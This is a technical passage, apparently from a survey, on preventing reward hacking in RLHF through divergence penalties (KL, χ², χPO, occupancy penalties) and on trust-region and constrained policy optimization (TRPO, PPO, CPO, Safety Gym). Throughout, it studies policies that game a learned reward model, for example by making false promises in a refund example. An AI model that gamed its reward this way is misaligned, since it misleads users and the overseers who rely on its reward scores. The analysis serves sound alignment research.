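With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 at a divergence of χ² = 1. The bound falls to zero at χ² = 2.78, so it no longer guarantees any gain beyond that point, and at χ² = 4 it is −0.25. To maximize the bound, a developer would subtract from the proxy reward a penalty equal to √χ² times √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a more accurate proxy needs a weaker penalty.

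The bound can be too cautious even for a good policy. In the refund example, r is 0.40. Always giving the honest refusal raises the true reward by 0.024, but the theorem guarantees only that it falls by no more than 0.009. Estimating r also requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's replies. If the sample doesn't include the false promise, the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

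### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

The divergence in the theorem compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions chosen in each situation. Small differences in actions can add up to a large difference in which situations a policy reaches.

Suppose a base policy for a diabetes patient gives the lower of two insulin doses half the time, and the trained policy gives it 60 percent of the time. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.02. But over 100 steps, the average number of lower doses rises from 50 to 60, an increase of two standard deviations, which could take the patient's glucose out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based on actions alone fails to give a general guarantee like theirs.

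For a language model that writes a single reply to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the policy does not influence which prompts it receives. They differ for an agent whose messages and tool calls affect what it sees next.

Occupancy measures have no convenient formula, so ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization) trains a second network to tell the two policies' situations and actions apart, and uses its output to estimate the ratio between their occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. In the language-model column, a large reward model stands in for the true reward.

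| Penalty | Traffic (×1,000) | Pandemic | Glucose (×1,000) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| χ² on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | same as actions | 9.07 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | same as actions | 7.07 |
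| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

In every environment, training without a penalty did far worse than not training at all. In glucose monitoring, penalties on states and actions recovered most of the possible improvement, while penalties on actions alone gave none. The choice between χ² and KL mattered much less. For the language model, the two differed by 0.13, which is less than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 across runs.

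These results use the coefficient that gave each method the highest true reward, so they show what each penalty can achieve with perfect tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more to a developer who cannot see the true reward and has to guess the coefficient.

### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy for the worst of them. They solve for that worst case exactly. If p is the proxy gain in standard deviations,

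$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,p \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

With r = 0.8 and p = 1, the new bound raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.8 at χ² = 1 and from −0.25 to −0.24 at χ² = 4. The guarantee still reaches zero at χ² = 2.78, so the new bound certifies the same policies as improvements. However, it can certify larger gains, and maximizing it can lead to a different policy.

In experiments, the new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. Some of ORPO's weakness came from its implementation. The network that estimates the ratio received too few updates, so the trained policy still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training that network longer reduced those visits.

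Liu and colleagues object that choosing ORPO's coefficient by true reward is infeasible. Their own method needs a value for r, so they tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This avoids using the true reward, but r is a property of the proxy and true rewards, and a good training result does not make the assumed value correct. Their worst-case scores also exclude episodes that reach situations the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. They report separately how often this happens.

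### Why KL tolerates rare responses

KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a response, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. If the base policy gives a response one time in a million, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 can give it up to 9.5 percent of the time. With a χ² divergence of 1, the limit is about 0.1 percent.

The refund example shows the effect of this difference as the penalty weakens. The table gives the policy that maximizes the reward-model score minus either β times KL or β/2 times χ².

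| β | False promises, KL | True reward, KL | False promises, χ² | True reward, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.676 | 2.1% | 0.686 |
| 0.05 | 37.7% | 0.473 | 5.1% | 0.670 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.102 | 11.0% | 0.634 |

The comparison at equal β favors χ², because a developer using KL could choose a larger β. With the best β for each penalty, the true reward is 0.679 for KL and 0.687 for χ², compared with 0.676 for the base policy. In this example, the main advantage of χ² is that a poorly chosen β reduces the true reward much less than it does with KL.

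### χPO and direct preference training

Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Conversely, any policy implies a score for each response, equal to β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for the prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until the implied scores fit the preference labels.

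χPO replaces DPO's log z with z + log z, where z = π/π₀, and clips large differences in score. With β = 0.1, making a response ten times as likely as it is under π₀ raises its implied score by 0.23 under DPO and by 1.13 under χPO, so the same labels change the policy much less under χPO. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the ideal χPO policy makes no response more than about 21 times as likely as π₀ does, up to a constant factor. With a KL penalty, the corresponding limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

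The bound for χPO has the same three terms as the one for InferenceTimePessimism. The only coverage it depends on is that of the comparison policy, whereas DPO's performance generally depends on the coverage of the worst-covered policy that training might produce. The best β again depends on the unknown coverage coefficient C. Choosing β without using C still gives a guarantee, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C.

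A small example from the same work shows how DPO can fail. The base policy gives a safe reply worth 0.5 half the time and a worthless reply almost all the rest of the time. Two other replies each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and only the comparisons can show which is which. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither of these rare replies appears, and the fitted reward may then favor the one worth 0.

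With β = 0.032, DPO would give the wrong rare reply almost every time and lose 0.5 relative to the safe reply, while χPO would give it 0.8 percent of the time and lose 0.004. With the best β for this case, 0.145, DPO would lose 0.03. Huang and colleagues also describe a more elaborate problem in which no β works for DPO.

When β is small, DPO in this example also lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, a puzzling effect that practitioners have reported. Probability moves to a response outside the data, so every response in the data becomes less likely.

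Huang and colleagues tested both methods on summarizing posts, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The difference is within the standard error at the standard setting (first row). χPO degraded far less when the penalty was too weak or training went on too long, as the theory predicts.

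The guarantee assumes that a reward explains people's choices. Huang and colleagues prove that if people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover one good policy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail even more badly when reward-model scores have no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily small.

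Suppose the base policy's reply scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy replies as the base policy would, except that with probability 10/t it keeps sampling from the base policy until a reply scores above t, and gives that reply. These replies score 1.5t on average, so the overall average rises by about 15 for any large t.

| Score t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL | χ² |
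|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

As t grows, the KL penalty approaches zero and the χ² penalty grows without bound. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward barely changes, because the new policy almost always behaves like the base policy. "Catastrophic" here means an enormous gain in score brings no real improvement. A χ² penalty prevents this only when the scores have finite variance.

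Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty enough makes the true reward arbitrarily large if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit. They acknowledge that this independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. In the refund example, the error and the true reward are clearly related, since the worst reply has the highest score.

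The scores that two open reward models gave to random text and a chat model's replies looked mostly light-tailed. The experiments also included a search for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score at a KL divergence of 13.35. Sampling reveals little about the most extreme scores, and future reward models may differ, but developers can rule out heavy-tailed scores by clipping them.

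### Penalizing uncertainty directly

The analysis of χPO assumes that the base policy generated the responses that people compared. Developers often violate this assumption by training on comparisons of responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they cannot obtain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, replace the missing probabilities with disagreement among several policies. Their method, PEPO, works as follows:

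1. Split the comparisons into separate subsets.
2. Train a small adapter on each subset with a cautious version of DPO.
3. Give each response a weight based on the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies assigns to it.
4. Draw responses from one policy, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by that policy's probability for it.

A response that only one policy favors is rarely accepted. Disagreement among the policies also slows sampling. If the weights sum to 0.1, it takes about 30 draws to have a 95 percent chance of accepting a response, although PEPO also has a faster token-by-token approximation. PEPO improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Its guarantee covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, so it does not extend to how these models generalize to new prompts.

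Developers who do train a reward model can subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by letting an adversary lower the reward, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from the developer's beliefs about it. If those beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the resulting reward is

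$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1, a false promise with a mean score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4 gets an adjusted score of 0.1. A refusal with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets 0.69, so the refusal ranks higher.

The formula reuses the β from the training objective as its second coefficient. Hahami and colleagues do this "for simplicity" and note that the two coefficients need not match, so a developer may still have to tune the second one. Estimating σ is also difficult. With five reward models, the relative error in σ² is about 71 percent, and models trained on similar data can give the same wrong scores. The work is theoretical and includes no training experiments.

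A penalty can also depend on a response's features instead of its probability. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that token-level penalties restrict training too much because they penalize harmless changes in wording along with harmful ones. In their reward model's internal representation, responses that exploited the model's errors were far from those of the initial policy, while normal responses stayed close, so their method penalizes that distance. They also track the share of responses that are statistical outliers, as a signal for stopping training early.

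### Collecting comparisons during training

Pessimism is most useful when the comparisons are fixed. If people keep comparing the current policy's responses, they can correct an overrated response soon after the policy starts to favor it. A common greedy procedure samples responses from the current policy, collects preferences, refits the reward model, and updates the policy with no bonus for exploration.

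Earlier work had bounded this procedure's total regret over T rounds by a constant times log T. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, argues that even this slow growth comes from how the bound measures regret. The bound compares the current policy with the ideal KL-penalized policy, both of which sample their responses. A small error in the fitted reward changes the sampling probabilities and adds regret even when the best response is already ranked first. If the squared error falls like 1/t, its sum over T rounds grows like log T.

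Kang instead counts only the loss from the response with the highest fitted reward. If the best response to every prompt is better than all others by at least a fixed margin, small errors in the fitted reward cause no loss. Kang proves that the total regret then stays below a constant, however long training continues. In a simulation with six possible responses, the regret per round fell to nearly zero within 100 rounds, and the total stopped growing.

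The constant in the theorem is far too large for the bound to predict that result. For pairwise comparisons, rewards between −1 and 1, and a KL coefficient of 1, the constant is more than 2.7 million times the largest possible loss in a round, even if a wrong reward model is very easy to detect. The bound is therefore vacuous for the first 2.7 million rounds.

The new measure also describes a system that developers rarely deploy, one that searches everything the base policy could write for the response with the highest fitted reward, with no penalty for leaving the base policy. This search is safe under Kang's assumptions that at least one candidate reward model is exactly right and that new comparisons keep arriving. With a fixed dataset, the same search would find the false promise.

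### The penalty in current training recipes

Recent recipes disagree about whether to use a penalty, and those that keep it still use KL. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a language model for catalytic materials, uses a KL penalty to keep its language from degrading, its output format from changing, and its responses from exploiting the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a recipe for long training runs on reasoning tasks, found a KL penalty to be a stronger and more stable way to keep the model's outputs varied than the other techniques it tried.

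The same recipe cites four works that argue for removing the penalty because models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason in steps. It responds that this argument often concerns models without supervised fine-tuning, and that the penalty still helps models that have had it.

When a program checks answers exactly, the correlation r is 1, and the correlated-proxies theorem gives a recommended penalty of zero. But the theorem covers only the reward being optimized. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty, the objective does not refer to the base model, so training may erase other abilities. A policy that solves every problem in one rigid style gets the same reward as one that keeps the base model's full range.

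*Scaling Up RL* also found that the KL term can come to dominate the objective as training continues, which slows further learning. To prevent this, it periodically replaces the base policy with a recent copy of the trained one. This weakens any guarantee based on coverage, because the limits on how far each stage can move from its base policy multiply. If each of three stages can make a response ten times as likely, the final policy can make it a thousand times as likely as the original did. This doesn't make the reward less reliable if it comes from an exact checker. With a learned reward model, the developer would need new comparisons at each reset, because the old ones cover responses from an earlier policy.

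## Sizing policy updates and enforcing safety constraints

A penalty for moving away from a fixed base policy limits how far a policy can change over all of training. Developers also limit the size of each update, because the data for an update come from the policy before the update and become less reliable as the policy changes. The theory behind limiting each update led to PPO, the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models and one of the two tested on BRIDGE.

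### Why an estimated gain can mislead

Suppose the customer-service assistant almost never offers discounts. Offering one only at step 3 or only at step 5 would raise its return by 0.2, but offering both would lower it by 0.6. An action's advantage is the return from taking it once and then following the current policy, minus the current policy's average return from the same situation. Each discount therefore has an advantage of 0.2.

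A new policy offers each discount independently with probability α. Adding up the advantages gives an estimated gain of 0.4α, but the true gain is 0.4α − α².

| α | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

The estimate is wrong only in episodes where the new policy departs from the old one twice, which have probability α². For small α, the error is therefore much smaller than the gain.

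### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to choose a step size. The usual method at the time, called greedy, estimated the value of every action and then switched entirely to the actions with the highest estimates. If the estimates are off by up to e, the new policy can be worse by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 1.98, which is larger than the whole scale and therefore guarantees nothing.

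Kakade and Langford's alternative, conservative policy iteration, creates a new policy that at each step follows the greedy policy with probability α and the current one otherwise. Let A be the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions in the situations that the current policy visits, and R the largest reward per step. They prove that setting α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) raises the return by at least A²/(8R), on a scale where the return is at most R.

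With γ = 0.99, A = 0.1 and R = 1, the new policy follows the greedy one on 1 step in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. Because performance lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm can make at most 800 such gains before it reaches a policy that the greedy method can no longer improve by that much.

But after 800 updates, a developer would have to store 801 policies to run the mixture. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no version of conservative policy iteration for function approximators, such as neural networks, yet keeps the guarantee for each update.

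### TRPO's guarantee

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any policy that chooses actions at random, including a single neural network. They prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{estimated gain} \;-\; C\cdot\mathrm{KL}_{\max}, \qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the old and new action distributions in any situation, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. ε limits how much one action can matter, as the recoverability constant μ does in DAgger's bound.

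In the proof, the two policies run side by side and choose the same action as often as possible. They then differ at any step with probability at most α, the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between their action distributions. Errors again require the policies to differ at least twice, which gives a term in α², and α² is at most the KL divergence. The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of an episode. The formula squares it because the number of pairs of steps where the policies can differ grows with the square of the length.

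With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so an estimated gain of 0.1 is certain to be a real improvement only if the KL divergence is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Schulman and colleagues allowed 0.01 in their locomotion experiments, about 4,000 times as much. At that divergence, the theorem subtracts 396 from the estimated gain, although rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to at most 100. A later version of the theorem replaces the 4 with a 2, and a tighter inequality between total variation and KL halves the penalty again, but 0.01 is still about 1,000 times too large.

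### From a penalty to a constraint

An algorithm that maximized the right-hand side of the theorem at every update would never reduce the true return if its advantage estimates were exact. Schulman and colleagues found that its steps would be very small, so their method, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), instead maximizes the estimated gain subject to a fixed limit δ on the divergence. They chose a fixed limit because a smaller penalty coefficient was hard to set reliably. TRPO limits the average divergence over visited situations, because limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every situation.

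They could test the maximum only on cart-pole, a balancing task, with a six-parameter policy. The maximum version learned somewhat more slowly than the average version. On harder tasks, TRPO taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. An older method that used a fixed penalty coefficient never got the robots to hop or walk forward, even with the best of several step sizes.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later derived a bound that uses the average divergence, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used such a bound to show what TRPO's constraint guarantees. If the estimates are exact, one update reduces the return by at most

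$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any situation, which is small when the policies are similar. With ε = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 1,400 points, although the largest possible loss is 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

### From a constraint to clipping

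TRPO needs expensive second-order calculations. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the training objective. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A its estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\bigr),$$

where clip moves r to the nearest value in the given range and c is typically 0.2. If a good action had probability 0.5, raising it above 0.6 earns nothing more. For a bad action, the incentive ends at 0.4.

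The clipped objective is a lower bound on the estimated gain, but not on the true gain. Even if every ratio stayed within 20 percent of 1, the total variation distance could be 0.1, in which case the lower bound from TRPO's theorem would again be 396 below the estimated gain.

| Algorithm | Limit on each update | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical version | Penalty of C times the largest KL divergence | The return never falls, if estimates are exact |
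| TRPO | Average KL divergence of at most δ | A limit on the loss, vacuous at usual settings |
| PPO | No reward for moving a ratio beyond 1 ± c | None |

The 2017 experiments compared these limits on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit, the average score was −0.39, largely because training did far worse than the random policy on one task. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, a KL penalty adjusted during training scored up to 0.74, and fixed KL penalties scored 0.62 to 0.72. Having some limit therefore mattered much more than the choice of limit.

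### Testing the theory behind the updates

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested how accurately policy gradient algorithms estimate the gradient, which sets the direction of each update. Standard implementations estimate it from about 2,000 steps of experience. On a simulated humanoid, such estimates correlated poorly with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million steps, and the correlation got worse as training progressed. In some cases it was zero or negative, even though the agents kept improving.

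PPO and TRPO use a second network to predict returns, which makes the advantage estimates less noisy. This network did well on its training objective, but its predictions differed from the true returns by about 50 percent. It was still valuable, since agents trained without such a baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured the true reward along the direction of an update. Early in training, this reward rose with the estimated gain, but later a higher estimated gain often meant a lower true reward. With far more data, TRPO's estimate matched the true reward much more closely, which suggests that the problem was sampling error, which TRPO's theorem doesn't account for. PPO's updates still pointed toward lower reward with the extra data.

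TRPO performed best in this study with KL limits of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13 on three tasks. These limits are 4 to 13 times the original 0.01, so tuning moved them even further from the limit the theorem requires.

### How much of PPO's advantage came from clipping

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine features in the standard PPO code that the original description of PPO barely mentioned or left out. These include rescaling rewards, normalizing observations and lowering the learning rate during training. The researchers added such features to TRPO and removed them from PPO. Each average reward below comes from training at least 80 agents.

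| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with extra features but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

In the usual comparison, where PPO has the features and TRPO does not, PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and trails by 224 on Humanoid.

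PPO's clipping did not keep the probability ratios within the clipping range. PPO takes many gradient steps per update. At the first step every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and the size of the policy change depends on the learning rate and the optimizer. In training runs on Humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit, while the average KL divergence stayed small.

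When Engstrom and colleagues retuned the training settings, PPO without clipping did nearly as well as the full version on two tasks and somewhat worse on Walker2d. The 2017 experiments, which gave the score of −0.39, kept the other settings fixed, so the two results need not conflict. The learning rates chosen for PPO without clipping were between about an eighth and a fifth of those for standard PPO, which probably kept updates small. The result is therefore evidence against the need for clipping, but not against the need for small steps.

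### A bound on constraint violations

The same theory applies to safety if a developer defines a cost as well as a reward. For example, a delivery robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends in the road, with a limit d on its average total cost. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, CPO (constrained policy optimization), maximizes the estimated gain in reward while keeping the estimated cost below d and the average KL divergence below δ. They prove that

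$$\text{true cost} \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_C is the counterpart of ε for costs. With ε_C = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the true cost can exceed the limit by 1,400. A robot that spent every step in the road would have a discounted cost of only 100.

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would increase the reward and satisfy the constraint every time, but say it would take "too-small steps in practice". CPO drops the penalties that give this guarantee and uses linear approximations of the constraints. If an update breaks the limit and the approximate problem has no solution, the next update only reduces the cost. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state in the cost.

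"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with a Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. On tasks such as running in a circle without leaving a safe area, CPO kept the cost close to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually satisfied the limit by the end of training but sometimes exceeded it earlier. With a simulated four-legged robot, its cost rose sharply once the robot learned to run, because λ could not rise fast enough. A fixed penalty did even worse on this task, since a coefficient of 1 led to huge costs and a coefficient of 5 kept the robot from earning any reward.

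### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Two years later, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on 18 of these tasks. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table gives results relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores costs. Violation is the excess over the limit at the end of training, and cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

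| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed less than half of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. The Lagrangian methods also had far lower costs over all of training, where CPO's guarantee for every update should have helped most. Ray and colleagues say that this contradicts the 2017 result, and OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the benchmark, calls the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better". Joshua Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, is also an author of Ray and colleagues' paper and the OpenAI post.

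Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors on harder tasks. The same errors did less harm to the Lagrangian methods, perhaps because those methods set their penalties differently. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so if it always underestimates the cost, it repeats the mistake. A Lagrangian method keeps raising λ as long as the measured cost is too high, whatever the reason.

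The comparison is limited because the researchers tuned the settings by hand, ran only three random seeds per task, and left out CPO's safety margin. The missing margin is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because in 2017 CPO had nearly satisfied its constraints without it. The Lagrangian methods were safer but earned lower returns. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian stayed safe but didn't accomplish the task, earning an average return of zero. CPO earned about half of PPO's return there, but it violated the constraint slightly more than PPO did.

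Later work still uses CPO as a baseline. *GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym into a broader benchmark, and OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists CPO alongside newer methods. One of these, PID-Lagrangian, adjusts λ using a rule from the feedback controllers in thermostats and industrial machines.

### Clipping in language models

The mismatch with the theory grows when PPO is used to train a language model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common variant, drops the network that predicts returns and compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that such a network is compute-intensive and noisy for language models, and that TRPO's calculations require too much compute at this scale. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, applied to each token.

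Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version of TRPO's bound for replies of T tokens without discounting. If the reward is at most 1 in size, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{estimated gain} - 2T(T-1)\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2,$$

where TV_max is the largest total variation distance at any token. For 500 tokens, the coefficient is 499,000, so an estimated gain of 0.1 is certain to be an improvement only if the distance never exceeds about 0.00045. Clipping at 0.2 would allow 0.1 even if it worked perfectly.

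Their second bound subtracts four times the expected sum of the distances over the reply. They describe it as tighter for long replies, but this depends on how the changes are spread across the tokens. If only five tokens in each reply change, the second bound permits a distance of 0.005 at each, 11 times as much as the first. If all 500 tokens change equally, it permits only 0.00005 at each, which is stricter than the first.

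Qi and colleagues also argue that clipping restricts the wrong changes. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the limit, but moves only about 0.01 of the total probability. Lowering another's from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, yet its ratio of 0.81 is within the limit. Developers also often generate replies with one program and train with another. The two can calculate different probabilities from identical weights, so a rare token's ratio may be far from 1 before any training.

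DPPO estimates the policy divergence directly and ignores a token's training signal if that signal would push the divergence past a chosen threshold. The simplest version measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, DPPO trained a 30-billion-parameter model more stably and efficiently than GRPO.

Allowing rare tokens to become much more likely is reasonable when a program checks the answers. It could be dangerous with a learned reward model, which is most likely to score wrongly the kind of response that was once rare, such as a false promise that becomes a hundred times as likely. TRPO's theorem takes the reward as given, so clipping may provide some protection against this risk that the theorem does not measure.

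Several other methods revise clipping in light of the theory. *TROLL* (2025) calls clipping a crude approximation and replaces it with a calculation that moves each token's distribution back inside a trust region. *BandPO* (2026) converts a limit on divergence into a clipping range that depends on the token's probability. *EPIC* (2026) multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to the current one, because earlier changes affect which texts the model reaches. If 100 tokens in a row each have a ratio of 1.01, each passes ordinary clipping, but the product of the ratios is about 2.7. *EPIC* achieved better reasoning performance than other forms of clipping.

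### Would small steps have come without the bound?

Researchers had reasons to keep policy updates small before they had a theorem. Kakade published the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by its effect on action probabilities, the year before conservative policy iteration. *Safe Policy Iteration* lists several other lines of work from the early 2000s onward that used small updates to stop policies from oscillating. Large updates also fail visibly, as the score of −0.39 shows, so developers would probably have learned to avoid them by tuning the learning rate.

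TRPO worked better than earlier methods because of its hard limit on divergence, which did not come directly from the theorem either. The theorem supports a penalty with a fixed coefficient, but in the 2015 experiments the fixed penalty failed at hopping and walking, and the hard limit succeeded. The size of that limit came from experiments. A guarantee of this kind does not require a KL constraint. In *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, Sun (2023) obtained such a guarantee by limiting the largest ratio weighted by advantage, and reports better results than TRPO and PPO.

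There is a stronger case that the bound helped researchers design and criticize algorithms. It linked the error in an estimated gain to the change in action probabilities and the episode length, neither of which a learning rate measures. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still starts from TRPO's inequality, and Qi and colleagues used the same theory to identify changes that clipping misses. Without the bound, small steps would probably still have become standard, but TRPO and the methods that followed might have looked quite different. In safety, the theory led to CPO, but a simple feedback rule with no guarantee for individual updates enforced the constraints better.

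## Limiting harm that cannot be undone

A bound on average loss lets a policy offset one bad episode with many good ones. Even constrained policy optimization limits harm only on average, and the agent learns what is harmful by causing harm. But a robot destroyed by driving into a canal has no later episodes to offset the loss. Alignment researchers have therefore looked for bounds that cover irreversible mistakes.

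### Why trial and error has no guarantee

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains the difficulty using an example with two actions, *a* and *b*. In world 1, the agent earns 1 point at every step as long as it chooses *a*, but choosing *b* even once puts it permanently in a state where it earns nothing, which Kosoy calls a trap. World 2 is the same with *a* and *b* swapped.

The agent has no information before its first choice, so it chooses action a with the same probability p in both worlds. Over H steps, it loses at least (1 − p)H on average in world 1 and at least pH in world 2. The two losses add up to at least H, so one of them is at least H/2. Every algorithm therefore loses at least half of the possible reward in one of the worlds, and a longer task does not reduce that share.

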